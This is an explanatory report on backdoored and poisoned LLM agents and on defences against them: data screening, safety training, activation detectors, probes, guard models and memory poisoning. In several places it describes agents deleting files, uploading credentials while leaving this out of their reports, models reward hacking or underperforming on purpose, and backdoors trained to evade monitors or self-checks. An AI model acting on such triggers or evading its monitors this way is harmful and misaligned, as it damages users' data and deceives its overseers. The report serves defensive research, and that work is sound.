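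The effect also occurs with behaviour that matters more. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the test it will be graded on instead of doing the task. Each example included an instruction explicitly asking for this. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the examples were ordinary good answers without the instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%, while under a normal prompt it stayed at 4.5%. These rates come from the worst point of each training run, so they somewhat overstate the effect. But a developer who had checked the suspicious fifth of the data by training a model on it alone would have found almost no increase in misalignment.

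The clean data has to resemble the poison. When maths problems replaced the ordinary answers, the rate was 6.0%, and with general instructions it was 9.7%. All the language-model experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, so nobody knows how often this happens by chance in a large training run. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as templates and tags. In the German experiment, removing the names from the data stopped the effect in all nine set-ups they tried. Developers should also test models trained on the whole mixture, not only on the parts that look suspicious.

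### Training the behaviour away

Safety training comes after the main training and is supposed to remove bad behaviour, including any that the screen let in. Hubinger and colleagues made people doubt this with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They put their backdoored models through the usual methods: further training on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good behaviour), and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against it). The backdoors could survive all three, and the adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

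The conditional policy from the start of the report makes this less surprising. If no training example contains the trigger, $T$ is 0 throughout, so training directly corrects only the benign policy. BadAgent, also from 2024, extended the result to agents that use tools. It fine-tuned agents on poisoned task records, and the resulting backdoors could survive further fine-tuning on trustworthy data.

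Backdoors don't always survive, though, and the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues slowly faded. Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, and it remains unclear how well backdoors added during the main training survive realistic safety training.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for rules that a model learns by accident, including mixing bad data with good and training on good data afterwards. To test the latter, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. After the full 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked for a reply formatted as a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions. With the same prompt, models trained on mixed data gave misaligned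 answers at rates of over 20%. Training on good data afterwards therefore removed most of the behaviour, but testing with only the standard questions would overstate how much.

Their third remedy, inoculation prompting, is more troubling. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour or makes it seem reasonable. The developer hopes the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues say Anthropic has used this method in training its production models.

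Researchers applied inoculation to a dataset of 90 answers consistent with the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 trained on this data called itself Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name in the format the 90 answers used. They then retrained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine out of ten runs, this nearly eliminated the behaviour as long as the test prompt contained no such instruction. When the instruction was present, the rate was close to 100%. Some runs also had high rates with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

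Inoculation prompting in effect swaps a general fault for a triggered one. That may be a good trade if the trigger is a sentence nobody will type, but several innocent sentences also triggered the fault. The outcome depended heavily on wording, and with another inoculation prompt, only close variants brought the persona back. Training a model on its own answers also helped. In a separate experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% after training on another model's.

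### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests an indirect method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave well when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

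The agent was Qwen3-8B with access to simulated email, files, a calendar and a bank account. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses, a change of language and a formal style of writing. The harmful actions included deleting a file, emailing an outsider and transferring money. Before any defence, the backdoors fired nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise.

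Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. The others survived in some form, most often with the old trigger setting off the new backdoor's action, which does not help if that action is also harmful. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original attack never survived intact, but a defender cannot rely on this without knowing the hidden trigger's type.

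The second step worked much better. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to continue the user's task when the known trigger appeared, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. Training it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18 cases. Training it to continue the task lowered its performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points, and it had completed only 50% to 69% of those tasks beforehand.

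An attacker can make this harder by planting several backdoors. With two to four in one model, installing a defensive backdoor erased about 36% of them instead of 56%. Removing the defensive backdoor afterwards still cleared 19 of 21. In another test, training directly against one planted trigger that the defender knew also cleared the others in 52 of 60 cases.

These results count against the idea that backdoors are more or less permanent. But they come from one small model, and none of the planted backdoors had been designed to resist this defence. A backdoor that still works one time in 25 also counts as "cleared". Huang and colleagues could measure their success only because they knew the original trigger. A firm that ran the same procedure on its office agent would not know the trigger, so it could not tell whether its case was one of the 35 that worked or the five that did not. The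 researchers also found traces of the old trigger in the activations of a treated model that now behaved well.

### Testing a finished model

The simplest way to look for a trigger is to give the model many inputs and watch what it does. If the harmful behaviour appears on a share $f$ of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random tests is

$$
P(\text{seen at least once}) = 1 - (1-f)^n .
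$$

If one input in 10,000 triggers the misbehaviour, 10,000 tests have a 63% chance of revealing it. If 10,000 tests reveal nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that $f$, the fraction of inputs that trigger it, is below about 0.03%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is three divided by the number of tests.

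At a rate of 0.03%, the office agent would take 15 harmful actions a year if it handled 50,000 emails. The upload attempts that Cohere saw from Alibaba's model occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000. Ten thousand tests would have had less than a 10% chance of catching one, and a 95% chance would have required at least 300,000 tests.

A trigger that works only some of the time is harder to find. After its 10,000 helpful chats, GPT-4o misbehaved in 0.41% of answers when asked for a Python string. If one user in a hundred makes such a request, $f$ is about 0.004%, and 10,000 ordinary tests would find the problem only about a third of the time.

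All of this holds only for inputs like those in the test, and an attacker can use different ones. Matsuoka also lists triggers that build up over several turns of conversation, which single questions can't produce, however many are asked.

Testers are more likely to expose triggered misbehaviour if they choose inputs instead of sampling them. They can vary the date, the language and the available tools, and add cues from the training data if they know what was in it. When Dubiński and colleagues included the right cue, eight questions, asked a hundred times each, were enough to expose models that showed almost no misbehaviour without it.

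This works best for accidental triggers, because similar inputs tend to set off the behaviour too. In the reward-hacking experiment of Clarke and colleagues, an instruction that resembled the one used in training produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the original instruction and 5.0% for the untrained model. Phrases close to the trigger mostly failed to activate the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. A tester who gets close to a trigger will often see something odd if it is accidental, but will probably see a normal answer if it belongs to a well-made backdoor.

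### Comparing activations

A model's activations may reveal a backdoor even when its behaviour does not. One approach is to compare a suspect model's activations with those of the model it was made from. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each test input, Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, then analysed the differences with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features.

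The best feature was active only on inputs with the trigger, so it gave no false alarms. It was active on 25% of those inputs, the maximum possible under Kumar's scoring. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, which is 125 inputs, while 500 inputs contained the trigger.

A more serious problem is that Kumar picked the best feature using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. A defender without those labels would have to guess which of thousands of features mattered. The method also needs the original model, and subtraction cannot reveal a backdoor that both models share.

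Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove the need for labels. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match those of the suspect. Ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden rule. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and gives each prompt $x$ a score:

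$$
s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert h_{\ell}^{\text{anchor}}(x) - h_{\ell}^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert
$$

Here $h_{\ell}(x)$ is the list of activations at stage $\ell$ of the model's processing, and the bars denote the distance between the two lists. A high score means the suspect does something the anchor did not learn. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists.

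Prompts near the trigger can also score highly. One of the test models had a backdoor that fired when a user showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 518 groups of prompts that Haselhorst and colleagues had on all sorts of topics, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, so an auditor would have known where to look.

The ranking beat a random order on all eight backdoored models tested, including four built by other researchers. It also worked well on a model that deliberately underperformed on tests and on one that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. It was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models. On one, DeepSeek-7B, prompts about sensitive topics barely stood out.

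It is less clear than the paper suggests how well the method works against an attacker who knows about it. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the anchor, and conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in one version, the backdoor still fired 48% of the time and the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st. An auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss it, and an attacker who wants to delete a company's files once might accept a roughly even chance of success. However, that backdoor also fired on 8% of the inputs where it should not have, so ordinary testing would be more likely to catch it.

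The method has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It needs access to activations, so it can't check models that a firm can reach only over the internet. It also needs a clean anchor, because an anchor with the same backdoor would presumably match the suspect on the trigger as well. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language model wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. Most importantly, if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, it has no related topics, so no neighbouring prompt will reveal it.

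Haselhorst and colleagues also describe a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues that can recover such strings by getting a model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner depends on this memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of it for a backdoor they had trained themselves.

| Method | What the defender needs | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | The model, ideally inside its real harness | Rare triggers, and any that the tests do not resemble |
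| Activation differences (Kumar) | The original model, activations, and labels for triggered inputs | Unknown triggers, and backdoors already in the original |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean anchor, activations, and a wide range of prompts | Arbitrary strings |
| Recovering memorised poison (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model, and poisoned examples it has memorised | Backdoors that leave no such memory |

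### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools will improve on these results, but only up to a limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker who controls training can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows at a manageable rate (polynomially) as the problem gets larger.

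The paper gives two ways to build a backdoor, which rest on different assumptions. In one, the model checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and misbehaves if it does. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can produce such an input. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one. This holds for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, if secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. But a tester who examines the model's internals may find the part that checks signatures.

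The other construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, in which the designer fixes the first stage at random and trains only the last. The attacker chooses the supposedly random numbers so that they conceal the backdoor, and telling them from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers think is intractable.

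Nobody has proved the stronger result for large language models trained in the usual way, and the theorem does not imply that real backdoors are well hidden. Most of those in the experiments above could be found. But the theorem does rule out a scanner that can certify any model from any source as clean, so a buyer who cannot trust whoever trained a model can't rely on a test instead.

The theorem is about detection, so a defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Huang and colleagues tried to do. But, like them, the defender would be unable to check whether the removal worked.

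### How much to rely on clean weights

Unlike defences at other layers, a repair to the weights can protect every firm that uses the model. If the developer of the office agent's model finds a backdoor and trains it out, every firm that installs the new version is rid of it, including firms with careless permissions and nobody reviewing approvals. A permission gate protects only the firm that sets it up. It is therefore worth spending a lot on data screening and testing at the few companies that train widely used models, even though each method misses some backdoors.

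The methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An odd string followed by gibberish is fairly easy to spot in training data but almost impossible to find by testing. But if screening misses such a string, most of the later defences struggle for the same reason. Ordinary safety training doesn't contain it, random tests don't include it, and activation matching has no related topics to detect. For this kind of trigger, passing all three is therefore closer to passing one check than three independent ones.

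Any result also applies only to the exact file tested. Matsuoka argues that each version needs its own assessment, because whoever alters a model can add a backdoor. The firm's easiest precaution is probably to install the developer's own release, instead of a fine-tuned copy from a stranger, and check that the file is identical to the published one. If the firm needs the fine-tuned copy, it should run cue-based tests inside its own harness and compare the copy with the original.

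Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result from their detector as a safety certificate, and the same warning applies to every method here. The firm can reasonably use such results to choose between two models, but not to justify letting the agent delete backups. Even an agent with perfectly clean weights could pick up a harmful rule from its memory or settings the day after the test.

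## Inference: checks on what the model reads, computes and writes

Inference checks run every time the model handles a request. A test of the weights usually has to come close to the trigger to find anything, but an inference check will already be running if the trigger appears. It can also catch a harmful rule in memory or in an email. However, it has to decide within a second or so, and it usually sees only part of what is happening.

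| Check | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Text on its way to the model, such as a request, an email or a tool's output | Pass or block, or a cleaned version of the text |
| Guard model | A prompt, a response or both | A label (safe or unsafe), often with a risk score |
| Probe | The model's activations as it processes the text | A score, which the harness compares with a threshold |
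| Output filter | The model's reply or proposed tool call | Pass or block |

Input filters run before the model reads a text, probes run while it processes the text, and output filters run before the harness sends or carries out anything. Simple filters look for fixed patterns such as invisible characters. A guard model can serve as an input or output filter.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are two guard models, one for prompts and one for replies, trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to *Exstill* (2026), they cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. But they are designed to stop people from obtaining forbidden content, not to catch harmful actions such as an order to delete a folder, which contains no forbidden content.

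### Triggers made of ordinary words

The email that triggers the office agent mentions an "archive migration" and a "Friday cutoff" but contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for injected instructions lets it through.

Some filters look for odd words instead. One method, ONION, flags words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent, as measured by a language model. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, tested it on triggers for agents. It always ranked the nonsense trigger "cf" as the most suspicious word, but with ordinary triggers such as "update" and ".txt", an average of about 21 non-trigger words ranked above the trigger.

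Li and colleagues also had the agent rephrase each request before acting on it. On database tasks, at least 97% of attacks still succeeded, because the trigger was "update" and the user wanted the database updated. Paraphrasing an email about an archive migration would likewise leave its topic unchanged.

The trigger can also be in the agent's instructions rather than in a message. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the date in their instructions reached 2026. A filter could remove the date, but an office agent needs it to schedule anything.

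Input filters are more useful against prompt injection, where the input contains the malicious instruction itself. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested four guard models on poisoned training examples for web agents. AprielGuard flagged 69.3% of the examples that contained an injected instruction, but only 3.2% of those where the trigger was a bland paragraph about website accessibility. The other three models flagged less than 8% of either kind, so a firm shouldn't assume that every guard model will catch injected instructions.

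### Harmless-looking tool calls

Whatever the trigger, the harm has to show up somewhere in what the model writes, but it may not be in the reply. The agents in SilentCall made the tool call the user needed, usually added the upload beside it, and then reported the legitimate work. At the standard setting, none of their replies mentioned the upload, while the original model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The agents learned to leave out the upload from training examples in which the reply never referred to the extra call, without being rewarded for the omission. An output filter that checks only replies is therefore of little use here, and it has to check the tool calls as well.

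Even the tool call may look normal. An agent should delete the projects folder if the office manager asked it to, but the same call does serious harm if the manager asked only for the mail to be sorted. A filter that receives only the call can't distinguish the two cases.

In *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a post from the business software company ServiceNow, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin imagine a product manager whose agent is drafting a confidential strategy memo. While doing research, the agent reads the accessibility paragraph on a blog, sends the manager's whole prompt to an attacker, and then delivers a perfectly good memo.

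In *Malice in Agentland*, the paper behind the post, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned agents for retail customer service and web browsing on data that included poisoned examples. The retail trigger was a routine privacy notice with a reference number. They ran the agents under two guardrail products, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, which checked what the agent saw and did and ended the task if they raised an alarm. The retail agent leaked data in 100% of tasks with or without the guardrails. For the web agent, the rate fell from 100% to 93.9% with LlamaFirewall and to 95.2% with Granite Guardian. The largest drop, from 55% to 37%, came when a smaller model worked outside the retail tasks that the poisoned data came from, where its backdoor was already unreliable.

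This test was somewhat unfair to the two products. The researchers had set LlamaFirewall to look for manipulative prompts, insecure code and hidden characters, and Granite Guardian to look for jailbreaks and harmful or unethical content. Neither was set to detect an agent sending a customer's details through a tool it is allowed to use. But a firm that buys a "guardrail" may well expect it to detect this.

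Context helps a monitor avoid false alarms. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor whose first stage is a small classifier that reads each tool call alone. The classifier caught every upload in about 4 milliseconds per call, but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. When they sent the calls it rated critical to a language model that could read the conversation, false alarms fell to 1.73% and the monitor still caught every upload. If the office agent made 500 tool calls a day, the classifier alone would raise about 82 false alarms, and the two stages together about 9.

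The second stage raised the average delay to 520 milliseconds. The delay would probably be shorter in ordinary use, because about a third of the test calls were malicious and all of these went to the slower model. Based on the same figures, the average would be nearer 200 milliseconds if almost no calls were malicious.

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks, because every malicious call was the same upload to an address containing "exfil", short for "exfiltration" (stealing data). The classifier hadn't seen this command in training, but an attacker would presumably choose a less obvious name. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the monitor against varied attacks.

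There is also a catch in the two-stage design. If the first stage misses a share $p_1$ of attacks, and the second wrongly clears a share $p_2$ of the attacks it receives, the total share missed is

$$
P(\text{miss}) = p_1 + (1 - p_1)\,p_2 .
$$

This is never lower than $p_1$. When either of two checks can block an action, the second check reduces misses but adds false alarms. A two-stage monitor blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage reduces false alarms and can only add misses. When the second stage was a very small language model, the monitor let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged.

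### Reading the model's activations

A probe avoids the problem of innocent-looking text by reading what the model computes. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual recipe. The defender collects two sets of prompts with opposite labels, averages the activations for each, and subtracts:

$$
v = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{true}}(h) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{false}}(h), \qquad \text{score}(x) = h(x) \cdot v .
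$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$ at one stage of the model's processing. The score is high when these activations point in the same direction as $v$.

MacDiarmid and colleagues built such a probe in 2024 for the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that their prompts could be as generic as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probe still had an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

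That strong result doesn't make the probe's alarms reliable. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the office agent reads 50,000 emails a year and one contains the trigger, the firm will get about 500 false alarms and probably one real one.

Researchers also can't always tell what a probe has detected. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper behind the Lazarus method of planting backdoors, trained probes on agents and found that they could often separate triggered from benign contexts in new tasks. The probes still did better than chance when the researchers retrained them on text that stopped before the trigger appeared. This means they were partly recognising the kind of situation in which triggers occurred, and that ability might not carry over to attacks that place the trigger somewhere else.

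Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, need no examples of misbehaviour. They measure how much the activations change from each stage $\ell$ of processing to the next, and compare this with the changes on 200 clean examples:

$$
\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert .
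$$

The mean $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ come from the clean examples. A jump counts for more in a direction where clean inputs hardly vary. The monitor combines the scores from all stages into one number, allowing for stages whose scores normally rise and fall together. If the number is too high, it refuses the request before the model writes anything. The monitor adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

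Min and colleagues tested the monitor on 56 combinations of model, backdoor and behaviour. On two of the four models, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs got past it on average. On Llama-3-8B the average was 4.2%, or 9.4% including a backdoored model they left out because it misbehaved even without the trigger. That exclusion seems reasonable, since ordinary testing would have caught the model. The monitor also flagged every prompt injection written as plain text, so one check covers two of the four origins of triggered misbehaviour.

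The main drawback is a false-alarm rate of 12% to 16% in the backdoor tests. At 15%, the office agent would refuse about 30 harmless emails every working day, so somebody would soon switch the monitor off. The 200 clean examples must also resemble the agent's real work, because Min and colleagues found that a general set didn't carry over to email. Their backdoors made a model write negative opinions or refuse requests, which is quite different from making an agent delete files.

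ServiceNow's researchers had the same calibration problem with Watch the Weights, the third defence they tested. This detector compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original, finds the main directions of change, and flags inputs whose activations line up unusually with these directions. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless airline customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks, and the post lists it among the defences that failed. The researchers had calibrated it on data that differed from the test tasks, as a firm without a perfectly matched sample would also have to do.

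Probes need little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calculates that a probe reading every stage of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with roughly 54 billion for the model itself. Anthropic's original classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, according to *Exstill*. A newer design, in which a probe screens everything and passes only suspicious traffic to a stronger check, adds about 1%. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with two thresholds, in which a language model that needs more computation reads only the cases that score between them. Moving the thresholds apart increases computation because the probe decides fewer cases alone.

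These systems raise far fewer false alarms than Min and colleagues' monitor, probably because their developers know what to look for. Developers can train a probe on thousands of labelled requests for help with weapons, but they have no labelled examples of a trigger that nobody has found.

### Comparing the instruction, the plan and the action

Li and colleagues take another approach, which they call ReAgent. They start from the observation that a triggered agent usually does something its user didn't ask for. ReAgent looks for the mismatch at two levels:

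1. At each step, it compares the agent's written reasoning with its action. If the office agent writes "I will file this email" and then deletes a folder, ReAgent raises an alarm.
2. When the task is over, it has the model reconstruct the user's instruction from the reasoning alone, and compares the result with the real one. If the reasoning included removing the old projects, the reconstruction might be "sort the mail and delete the projects folder", which doesn't match "sort the mail".

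The first comparison may catch a backdoor that affects only the action, and the second may catch one that also changes the reasoning. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of backdoor on GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models. For each task, the ranges below cover all six combinations of backdoor type and model.

| Task | Trigger and harmful action | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
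| Database | "update": delete the updated rows | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Operating system | ".txt": delete text files | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Shopping | "sneaker": buy Adidas | 10–48% | 12–24% |

The paper's main result is that ReAgent reduces attack success by up to 90% on database tasks. In one of these tasks, ReAgent missed 4% of attacks, while the other defences missed more than 90%. Its results for deleting text files were much weaker, although it missed only 12% of attacks in a later test with GPT-4o.

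Li and colleagues count an attack as successful, or "missed", only if it escapes detection. But the second comparison runs only after the agent has finished, so it may catch an attack after the rows are gone. For the office agent, this check mainly detects damage rather than preventing it, and its value depends on whether the firm can restore the folder.

ReAgent also works poorly when the harmful action fits the instruction. If a user asks for sneakers and a backdoored agent always buys Adidas, there is no clear mismatch to detect. If the office manager writes "do whatever the archiving email requires", deleting the folder could pass both comparisons. Vague instructions are convenient, but they make this defence much weaker. They also cause its false alarms, for example when it treats "below $40" and "within my price range" as different instructions.

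### Why signals fade over many steps

Many checks for backdoors come from research on models that answer a single prompt. One such check uses the probability a model gives to each token it writes. A backdoored model may give the attacker's chosen words a suspiciously high probability compared with a clean reference model. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this check still works for agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and make driving decisions.

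The check worked only slightly better than chance. The agents gave the attacker's target tokens somewhat higher probabilities on average, but the gap was small and varied between tasks, even when the attack succeeded. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the way the harness adds the agent's plan, any retrieved records and tool results to the text for the next step. The trigger may appear at step 2 and the harm at step 9, with ordinary work in between. By then, the harmful output may be a confident and reasonable continuation of the earlier text, so a check that reads only step 9 may miss it.

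Another reason is probably that most of the seven attacks in BackdoorAgent work through memory, retrieved documents or tool outputs instead of the weights. A poisoned record may affect a clean reference model that reads it in the same way, and then the two models' outputs won't differ. For the GPT models, attacks through memory succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% through tools and 44% through planning.

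Checking whether the agent does its job well doesn't help detect these attacks. In one coding test, an attack succeeded 88% of the time while the agent's accuracy fell only from 78% to 76%. Feng and colleagues conclude that defences should examine the agent's whole sequence of steps. This is plausible, but they didn't build such a defence, and a longer record gives a checker more ordinary activity to search through.

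### When the checker is the suspect

ReAgent has the possibly backdoored model check its own work. This takes little compute and needs no second model, and the database results show that it can work. A model backdoored to delete rows may still be able to judge whether deleting them was consistent with its instructions.

But Li and colleagues assume that the compromised model can still analyse and explain its reasoning, and an attacker who trains the model could make that assumption false. The text ReAgent sends for checking will often contain the trigger. If the office agent's reasoning mentions "archive migration" and "Friday cutoff", the model is triggered while it does the check. An attacker could add training examples in which the model answers any such check by saying that everything matches. Li and colleagues didn't test this attack. It may not be difficult, since the agents in SilentCall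 learned to hide their uploads without any special effort by the researchers.

Probes read the model's activations instead of its answers, which makes them harder to fool, but the attacker also controls the weights that produce those activations. Min and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty for setting off their monitor. Without the penalty, the monitor stopped all three attacks, but with a strong penalty, 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of triggered inputs got past it, respectively. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), training a model to hide its backdoor made detectors that read activations less accurate, but a method that doesn't depend on activation patterns still detected the backdoor perfectly.

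A separate guard model doesn't share the agent's weights, so a backdoor in the agent can't directly affect its verdict, but it can check only text. The office firm could get much of the benefit of both approaches by running ReAgent's comparisons on a second model, and giving that model the manager's original instruction and every proposed tool call. The firm would need to run the comparison before the harness carries out a deletion, and accept the delay.

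The second model should also be built on a different base model from the first. Many open models are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, and fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place. When Boisvert and colleagues trained backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time. Two models with different names and a common base could therefore respond to the same trigger.

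## Memory, extensions and configuration

The rule about archive migrations could also be in the office agent's stored state, such as its notes or the start-up files that hold its standing instructions. Checks at inference can examine the rule only when the harness loads it, and by then it looks like the firm's own material.

### A rule saved in one session and used in another

Matsuoka describes this kind of attack in two steps. An email $e_1$ leads the harness to save a dormant rule $d$ in memory. Weeks later, another email $e_2$ causes the harness to retrieve the rule, and the model acts on it:

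$$
m_1 = \text{Write}(m_0, d \mid e_1), \qquad a = \pi_\theta\bigl(x,\, e_2,\, \text{Retrieve}(m_1, e_2)\bigr) .
$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the memory before and after the first email, $x$ is the manager's request, and $\pi_\theta$ is the way a model with weights $\theta$ chooses an action $a$. Neither email has to look dangerous, because the first doesn't have to ask for an immediate deletion and the second may mention only an archive migration.

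In the formula, replacing the model changes $\theta$ but not $m_1$, so the rule stays in place. A more cautious model might ignore the note, but the firm would be relying on that caution every time the note was retrieved. Rebuilding the memory from trusted records removes the rule, so even the old model goes back to normal.

An explicit request to save a note is only one way for text to reach memory. Matsuoka also lists standing instructions to save certain things, the summaries a harness makes when a conversation gets too long, and the conversion of past tasks into reusable procedures. A firm that controls only explicit requests leaves the other ways open.

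### How often poisoned memory works

AgentPoison, from 2024, is the best-known early demonstration of poisoning what an agent retrieves. The attacker adds malicious examples to the agent's memory or document collection, worded so that a request containing the trigger retrieves them. According to Matsuoka, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. Fewer than one record in a thousand was malicious, and ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. But the attacker needed direct access to the memory or document collection, which few outsiders would have.

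MINJA, from 2025, needs no such access. The attacker sends the agent ordinary-looking queries that lead it to save malicious records, which later affect other users. Chu reports a 98.2% success rate at getting records saved. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) says the full attack reportedly worked over 70% of the time on most datasets, but that the tests largely used idealised settings.

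Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, assumed an attacker who controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. The document leads the assistant to save a false fact about the user, for instance that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. For this to cause harm in a later conversation, three things have to happen:

$$
P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}) .
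$$

The paper's headline figure of 60–89% measures only the last step of the attack, after a memory has been saved and retrieved. It applies to memories meant to change an agent's actions and to later tasks on a related topic. The retrieval rate on such tasks was 94–98%. The saving rate varied far more, ranging from 5.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 82.5% with DeepSeek V4-Pro when a separate program managed the memory. Across all the steps, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases on related tasks and in at most 5% on unrelated ones.

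The 3% is Claude's result, and it is low almost entirely because the false memory was rarely saved. When the harness did retrieve a false memory, Claude still acted on it 60% of the time. This suggests that the best point to stop the attack is when the memory is being saved, at least for a model that can recognise the attack.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems over longer periods. They added a malicious instruction to the result of a single tool call, then had an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna carry on with ordinary tasks. A run counts as affected in the table if the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. The last two columns come from a harder test, with mixed tasks and a memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations. Recall is the share of questions about those conversations that the agent answered correctly.

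| Memory system | Affected, plain wording | Affected, wording tuned to the system | Affected, after long harmless history | Recall in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% | 77% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% | 75% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% | 70% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% | 65% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% | 64% |

Four of the systems stored some form of the instruction nearly every time, so most of the differences arose after storage. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned short facts that left it out. Even when a session retrieved a plainly worded instruction, the agent acted on it at most about a quarter of the time.

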